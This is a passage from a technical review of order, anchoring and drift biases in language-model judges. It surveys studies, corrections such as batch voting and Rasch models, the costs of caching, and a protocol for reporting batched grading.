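One researcher wrote the 63 test items and ran the study. Five outside annotators agreed only weakly on the code items, which showed the largest effect. The study measured how far a model moved from its own earlier answers, not whether it became less accurate, so even a clear slope would not have established fatigue.

About 7% of the answers didn't contain a clear "yes" or "no". Most of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave replies such as "This depends on". Temkit estimates the overall effect size, $d$ (the average shift divided by the spread of the scores), at −0.17. Under the most extreme assumptions about the unclear answers, it could be anywhere from −0.32 to −0.03. The first version of the program that classified the answers was biased towards "no". Correcting it reclassified 1,643 answers as "yes" and moved $d$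 from −0.14 to −0.17.

The finding that the shift showed no trend with conversation length is more reliable than the estimate of the average shift. Unclear answers were about equally common after all three kinds of history, and errors in interpreting them could hide a trend only if those errors varied with the number of turns. However, the earlier turns were short verdicts on short items, and even 50 of them may not be demanding for a model.

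### Why drift can level off

An effect that reaches back only a few verdicts stops growing once the conversation is longer than that. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* found such short memories in the three judges that rated 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It modelled the chance of accepting proposal $v$ in slot $j$ as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_v + \beta_1 y_{j-1} + \beta_2 y_{j-2} + \beta_3 y_{j-3} + \gamma\,[j=1] + u.$$

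$\theta_v$ is the proposal's quality as the judge sees it. Each $y$ is 1 if the judge accepted the proposal that many slots earlier and 0 if it didn't. $\gamma$ applies only to the first slot, and $u$ makes the judge stricter or more lenient across a whole batch.

After controlling for quality, $\beta_1$ was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made them less likely to accept the next, which is a contrast effect. Only the previous verdict affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the previous three all affected Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5.4-mini, the previous verdict and the one three items back had an effect.

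Such an effect settles quickly. Gemini accepted 73.0% of items after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance, so if it accepts a share $p$ in one slot, it accepts $0.730 - 0.064p$ in the next. If it accepts 50% in the first slot, it accepts 69.8% in the second, 68.5% in the third and 68.6% from then on, even though every verdict still depends on the one before it.

The model has no term for a gradual trend, so it can't rule one out. But it predicts new data well. In 100 fresh batches, its prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed rates at which verdicts followed earlier ones.

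Temkit compares the plateau in the conversation experiment with the results of *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether models drift away from their instructions. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage in three formal bullet points, turn after turn, while the user asked for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. The researchers measured how far the model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. Over eight turns, the divergence went up and down but didn't keep growing.

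To find the level at which the divergence settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

which gives no further change when $D_t = -a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, so the level was 14.8. They interpret the negative $b$ as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays.

Random variation around a constant level would also give a $b$ of about −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a more typical one. The results are therefore good evidence that divergence didn't build up over eight turns, but not that anything brought it back down. In simulated customer-service conversations, divergence also stayed within a narrow range, and reminding the model of its goal lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. The models were small or old, and none was judging anything, so this work supports the plateau only by analogy.

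### Telling assimilation and contrast from fatigue

An experiment can separate assimilation and contrast from fatigue by varying both the mix of earlier verdicts and their number. The table gives invented acceptance rates for a judge that accepts 60% of items when it grades each one alone. The last row assumes that fatigue makes the judge default to "no".

| | 5 turns, mostly "no" | 50 turns, mostly "no" | 5 turns, mostly "yes" | 50 turns, mostly "yes" |
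|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation that levels off | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Contrast that levels off | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Fatigue | 58% | 45% | 58% | 45% |

If assimilation kept growing, it could look like fatigue in a conversation with many rejections. But after mostly "yes" turns it would raise acceptances, which we wouldn't expect from fatigue. Temkit's results vary with the content of the history and hardly at all with its length, so they resemble the first two rows much more than the third, whichever of those two is right.

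Assimilation and contrast also have different effects when the earlier verdicts in the conversation are the judge's own. With assimilation, an early run of rejections makes further rejections more likely, so two conversations about the same items can produce very different results. With contrast, a run of rejections makes an acceptance more likely, as with the asylum judges, so the average can stay steady while verdicts on individual items still depend on the order.

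### A random earlier score

A single earlier score for the same piece of work can shift a judge's grade more than 50 earlier verdicts can. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight models and 20 answers of moderate to good quality. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In a second, the prompt added that the answer was a revision. In a third, it also included an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

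The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
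| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower scores, though the difference was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B's scores didn't change detectably. For these two judges, the changes in pass rate were within the margin of error.

Psychologists call this kind of pull anchoring, a form of assimilation. In a classic experiment, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave higher estimates of the share of United Nations members that are African than people who saw it stop at 10. Every random score in the judge experiment was a failing one, so the judges may have responded to being told that the answer had already failed rather than to the number. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the extra information and 4.36 with it, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary,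 however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Testing random scores above the pass mark would show whether a judge can also be pulled upwards.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check 441 marketing messages for compliance with a company's rules. When the researchers supplied a wrong earlier label for 219 of them, accuracy on those messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of the 219 correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of these. Adding a sentence that told the model to disregard the earlier label prevented this loss of accuracy, but a similar warning didn't reduce the shift in scores on the summary.

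Claims about what other people thought have a similar effect. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, gave three decision models pairs of jokes, with a note that 80% of earlier readers preferred one and 20% the other, and told the models to judge only the text. Swapping the two percentages changed the probability of choosing a given joke by 4.8 points for Clef Flash, 13.5 for Jev and 27.8 for Perplexity Decider.

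### When an anchor helps

A scored example can make a judge slightly more accurate if it is a different piece of work from the one being graded. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each of about 1,750 questions. One response to each question was known to be the best. Before each response, the prompt showed an answer to another question and the score GPT-5.4 had given it. The judge picked the best response 71.7% of the time without an example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example and 73.8% with a poor one. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gain from a good example could easily be chance, and the gain from a poor one is about as large as the margin.

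The benefit disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each response, which gave 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a poor one. They think the example makes the judge use the scale more consistently, and that averaging already removes most of that noise. An example from a different kind of task worked as well as one from the same kind, which fits this explanation.

The same shift in scores would also have different effects in the two experiments. In one, all four responses to a question came after the same example, so an example that lowered every score by half a point would not change the winner. In the other, which used random scores, a half-point drop could push an answer below the pass mark. An anchor is therefore most likely to help when it gives real information about the scale, comes from another piece of work, and applies equally to everything being compared.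 An accurate earlier score for the item itself can still be useful, but the new verdict is then no longer an independent check on it.

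## Trials of remedies: permutation, correction and one item per prompt

If a verdict depends on the order of a batch, one remedy is to grade the batch in several orders and take a vote. Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) tried this in *BatchPrompt* with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their program shuffles the items, asks the model for one label per item, and repeats this for an odd number of rounds. Each item gets the label the model gave it most often.

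| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the batch | 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Model's answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The majority vote is "yes", which is correct, although two of the five orders produced the wrong answer. The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 320 questions of this kind. It was 90.6% with one question per prompt.

| Rounds | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 |
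|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 90.6% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 86.3% |

Nine rounds recovered all of the lost accuracy in batches of 32 and about three-quarters of it in batches of 64. GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered less than half of its loss in batches of 32, rising from 70.0% to 77.8%, compared with 86.8% on single questions. Voting only helps with items that the model gets right in most orders. If the rounds are independent, a nine-round vote is right 73% of the time on a question that the model gets right in 60% of orders, but only 27% of the time on one that it gets right in 40% of orders.

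Nine full rounds can also use more input tokens than asking every question separately. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model mark each answer "confident" or "not confident", and dropped a question once it got the same confident answer twice in a row. About 80% of questions needed only two rounds. With batches of 32 and up to five rounds, GPT-4 scored 90.9% using 108,000 input tokens, compared with 385,000 for single questions. In batches of 64, dropping questions early also raised accuracy after seven rounds, from 85.3% to 89.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the hard questions became easier because they ended up in smaller batches.

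### What nine orders leave

Xie and Alanwar measured how voting over several item orders affects individual decisions. They randomly divided the same items into batches of 25 in two different ways, had five small models grade every batch in nine orders, and compared the majority decisions from the two divisions. Voting over three orders left 71–76% of the disagreements between divisions, five orders left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60%. For Qwen3-4B on harmful comments, voting over nine orders reduced the share of decisions that differed between divisions from 13.3% to 6.9%.

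That is a small improvement for nine times the computation, especially since order had caused most of the flips. Part of the reason is that flips fall only with the square root of the variance in scores, so averaging nine scores divides the variance due to order by nine but only cuts flips to about a third. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how close each score was to the cut-off. By Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, nine votes would leave 42–45% of flips even if it made no difference which items shared a batch.

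However, an item's neighbours in the batch do affect the decision about it, and reordering the batch doesn't change them. Under the model, 4.5–8.9% of decisions would still differ however many orders were used. Drawing new batches for each round takes the same compute as reordering the old ones and averages over neighbours as well as order, so it is a better use of the extra rounds.

### Why voting keeps a shared shift

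Even grading items in new batches doesn't restore the verdicts they get alone. Suppose a model gives a comment a harm score of 2.2 when grading it alone, and the cut-off for flagging is 2. In batches, the comment's score averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from batch to batch. A single batch then flags the comment 25% of the time, and a majority vote over nine batches flags it only 5% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more stable but moves it further from the single-item verdict, because the average shift of 0.4 applies across all the batches.

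Xie and Alanwar took a majority over fifteen different batches, which disagreed with single-item grading on 8–18% of items, depending on the model and task. The average was 12.6%, compared with 16.0% for one batch, so fifteen times the work removed about a fifth of the disagreement. When they also set the cut-off so that batches gave as many positive decisions as single-item grading, the disagreement fell slightly, to 8–14% of items. Most of the shift therefore affects particular items rather than overall strictness.

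Grading an item alone doesn't always give the right verdict, and Xie and Alanwar caution that a prompt with one item is "no privileged context". After they adjusted the cut-off, single-item decisions differed from the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, about as often as one further batch differed from such a majority (11.0%).

Larger models achieved higher AUROC on harm when batching, but this doesn't settle which method is better either, because ties lower AUROC and these models gave 36–52% of comments the same level when grading them alone. With a finer score computed from the models' probabilities, batching changed AUROC by only −0.023 to +0.012 on harm and short answers. The stronger argument for single-item grading is that it prevents a student's grade from depending on who else handed in work.

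### Estimating bias together with quality

Statistical correction tries to remove a bias after the judging is done. PriDe does this by measuring a model's preference for certain letters and dividing it out. Other methods estimate the bias and the quality of the work at the same time. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use this model for pairwise verdicts with response A shown first:

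$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + \lambda_{A,r} - \lambda_{B,r}).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. The parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the abilities of the two chatbots that wrote the responses, $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first, and the $\lambda$ terms account for any bias judge $r$ has towards certain chatbots, such as those made by the same company as the judge. The data must include enough comparisons in each order to distinguish $\gamma$ from a difference in ability.

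On MT-Bench, Katoch and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at −0.165, which means the first of two equally good responses would win 46% of the time. They print a 95% interval from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The upper end is probably a misprint for −0.076, which would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. The correction matters for this dataset because responses from one Claude model appeared second far more often than first, so uncorrected win rates would overstate its quality.

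Katoch and colleagues also argue that randomising the order can't eliminate biases that differ in direction between judges. This is too strong for position bias, because a random order makes each response equally likely to benefit, whichever slot the judge favours. The bias still adds noise and pulls win rates towards 50%, but a statistical model with a position term can correct for that.

For scores on a scale, the usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model to include the strictness of each judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that several judges scored on several criteria:

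$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of judge $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of the step from score $c$ to the next. A judge whose severity is 0.5 higher than another's has 39% lower odds of giving any given summary the higher of two neighbouring scores.

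The main assumption is that a judge's severity is the same "for every summary". *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of the model treat a rater's severity as constant across the people being rated and independent of the order in which the rater graded them. Such a model would give one average severity to a judge that got stricter through a batch, so the late items would look worse than they are. Adding a slope for position fixes this if the order was random, but it can't correct a shift that differs from item to item, which is most of what Xie and Alanwar found. Katoch and colleagues also assume that a single number describes each chatbot's ability, although a chatbot may be good at programming and poor at poetry.

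In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's college admission exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). The Rasch model fitted these data poorly, partly because a judge's scores on different criteria depended on one another. Sunkavalli therefore used it only to describe the data and checked the conclusions against raw averages.

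A simpler correction used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how far each judge's average was off, then subtracted the difference. This reduced the judges' typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and also rescaling the scores reduced it to 154. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. The correction cut this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Correcting a judge's average can't fix errors in how it ranks individual essays. Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove a bias they all share.

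### What one item per prompt costs

Sending each item in a separate request rules out effects of position and neighbouring items, but the provider bills the shared instructions again each time. Prompt caching reduces that cost without combining the items, because the server stores its calculations on the instructions and reuses them. According to *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026), each request must still attend to the whole shared text for every token it generates, so caching saves only part of the computation.

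Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each item takes 100, a batch holds 25 items, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. The input cost per item, in tokens at full price, is:

- alone: $1{,}000 + 100 = 1{,}100$
- alone with caching: $0.1 \times 1{,}000 + 100 = 200$
- batched: $1{,}000/25 + 100 = 140$
- batched with caching: $0.1 \times 1{,}000/25 + 100 = 104$

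Without caching, grading items one per prompt costs almost eight times as much as batching them, but caching reduces this to just under twice as much. Voting changes the comparison because each round means paying for the items again.

| Method | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt | 1,100 | 200 |
| Batches of 25, one order | 140 | 104 |
| Batches of 25, five orders | 700 | 520 |
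| Batches of 25, nine orders | 1,260 | 936 |

With caching, even two rounds of batches cost 208, more than grading every item alone. Voting over orders is therefore hard to justify in this example unless caching is unavailable. When only the single-item prompts use caching, they also cost less than batches of fewer than ten items.

Xie and Alanwar, who give these formulas, note that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price or less on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newer ones, but that these models cache shared text only above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Instructions of 1,000 tokens will be too short for some models. Adding worked examples until the instructions reach 4,096 tokens would bring the cost per item to about 510, less than half of 1,100, though the examples might change the grades. The instructions also have to come before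 the item, because caching covers only the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

These figures leave out the one-time charge for storing the instructions and the cost of output. If the model reasons at length before each verdict, output may cost more than all the input, and batching may save money mainly because the model reasons less.

### Masks that hide the neighbours

People who run their own models can keep items apart within a single prompt. An attention mask adds a number $M_{tu}$ to the attention score that token $t$ gives to token $u$:

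$$M_{tu} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \text{ is in the instructions or in the same item as } t,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) uses an attention mask to answer many questions at once. For each answer, the mask sets the scores of the other questions and their answers to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. The answer can therefore draw only on the shared instructions, the passage its question is about, the question itself and the part of the answer already written.

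Even when the items are masked, an item's slot could still affect its verdict, because the model also receives a number for each token's position. In the example above, the first item would start at token 1,001 and the twenty-fifth at token 3,401. Every item therefore has to start from the same position number, and labels such as "item 14" have to be removed. The mask must also cover the verdicts. Xie and Alanwar point out that in three earlier methods, the text generated after the items could still draw on all of them.

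*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) applies the same idea to answer options. The options share position numbers and can't attend to one another, so the model processes each one as if it were the only option. This removes option-order bias by design, but the model can no longer compare options while reading them. Customers of a hosted model usually can't change its attention mask, so they need separate requests to isolate the options.

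### Drift without fatigue

Even with a thousand fresh contexts, the curve can slope downward if something outside the prompts, such as server load, changes during the run. Thinking Machines Lab, in work that Willison (2025) quotes, traces most of the variation between identical requests to changes in this load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number it combines can affect rounding, which can change a close decision. When Xie and Alanwar repeated their prompts on a different type of graphics chip, 0.4–2.8% of decisions changed. These effects could differ between the night and the working day, but there is no obvious reason for them to make verdicts steadily harsher.

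A new model version can shift scores much further. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a new version without notice. If an alias switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a run, the second half would score 133 points lower. A smoothed curve could make this sudden drop look like a gradual decline. Each comparison also reflects any changes in the software that serves the model.

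Anchor items reveal such changes. An anchor is a piece of work that the judge scores repeatedly during the run, each time in a fresh context. Its text stays the same, so apart from noise, its score changes only if the judge changes. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays before and after a change would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The other, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays.

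In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested anchors in a continuous stream of 1,200 items, with a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. The switch raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-labelled anchors and one anchor check for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Even the better set-up took a median of about 500 items to detect the change, so a short run could end first.

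Repeating an ordinary significance test on the anchors after every new score makes false alarms more likely. On the first dataset, this practice raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method, which controls the error rate over the whole run, raised them in 3%. A simpler solution is to choose one comparison in advance, such as the anchors' scores at the start and end.

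Sending the items in random order gives a second check. If essays go out in alphabetical order, a change of model halfway through penalises or favours students whose surnames come late in the alphabet, and nobody can tell a stricter judge from weaker essays. In random order, the average scores of the two halves should differ only by chance unless the model changes. With 1,000 essays and a standard deviation of 180 points, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 32 points at the midpoint. That would catch most of the shifts in the table, but not the one of 19 points. Random order doesn't correct the scores of essays graded after the change, so those scores need recalibrating or the essays need grading again.

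### A reporting protocol for batches

Anyone who still has to batch can take these steps and report the results:

1. Work out the price of one item per prompt with caching, and grade ambiguous or high-stakes items alone if possible.
2. Assign items to batches and slots at random. Ask for a label with every verdict, and record the slot, the neighbours, the exact model version, the settings and the time.
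3. Grade about 400 of the items alone and in two different random sets of batches. Report how many decisions differ between single and batched grading and between the two sets, next to the number that change when only the item labels do. This needs no human labels, and 400 items measure a flip rate of 13% to within roughly 3 points.
4. Report average scores by slot, and accuracy by slot if some items have known answers. Count missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.
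5. When voting, draw new batches for each round, and report how often the final decisions still differ from single-item grading.
6. Repeat one complete anchor batch, with the same items in the same order, at the start, at random times during the run and at the end. An anchor placed among new neighbours could change because of them.
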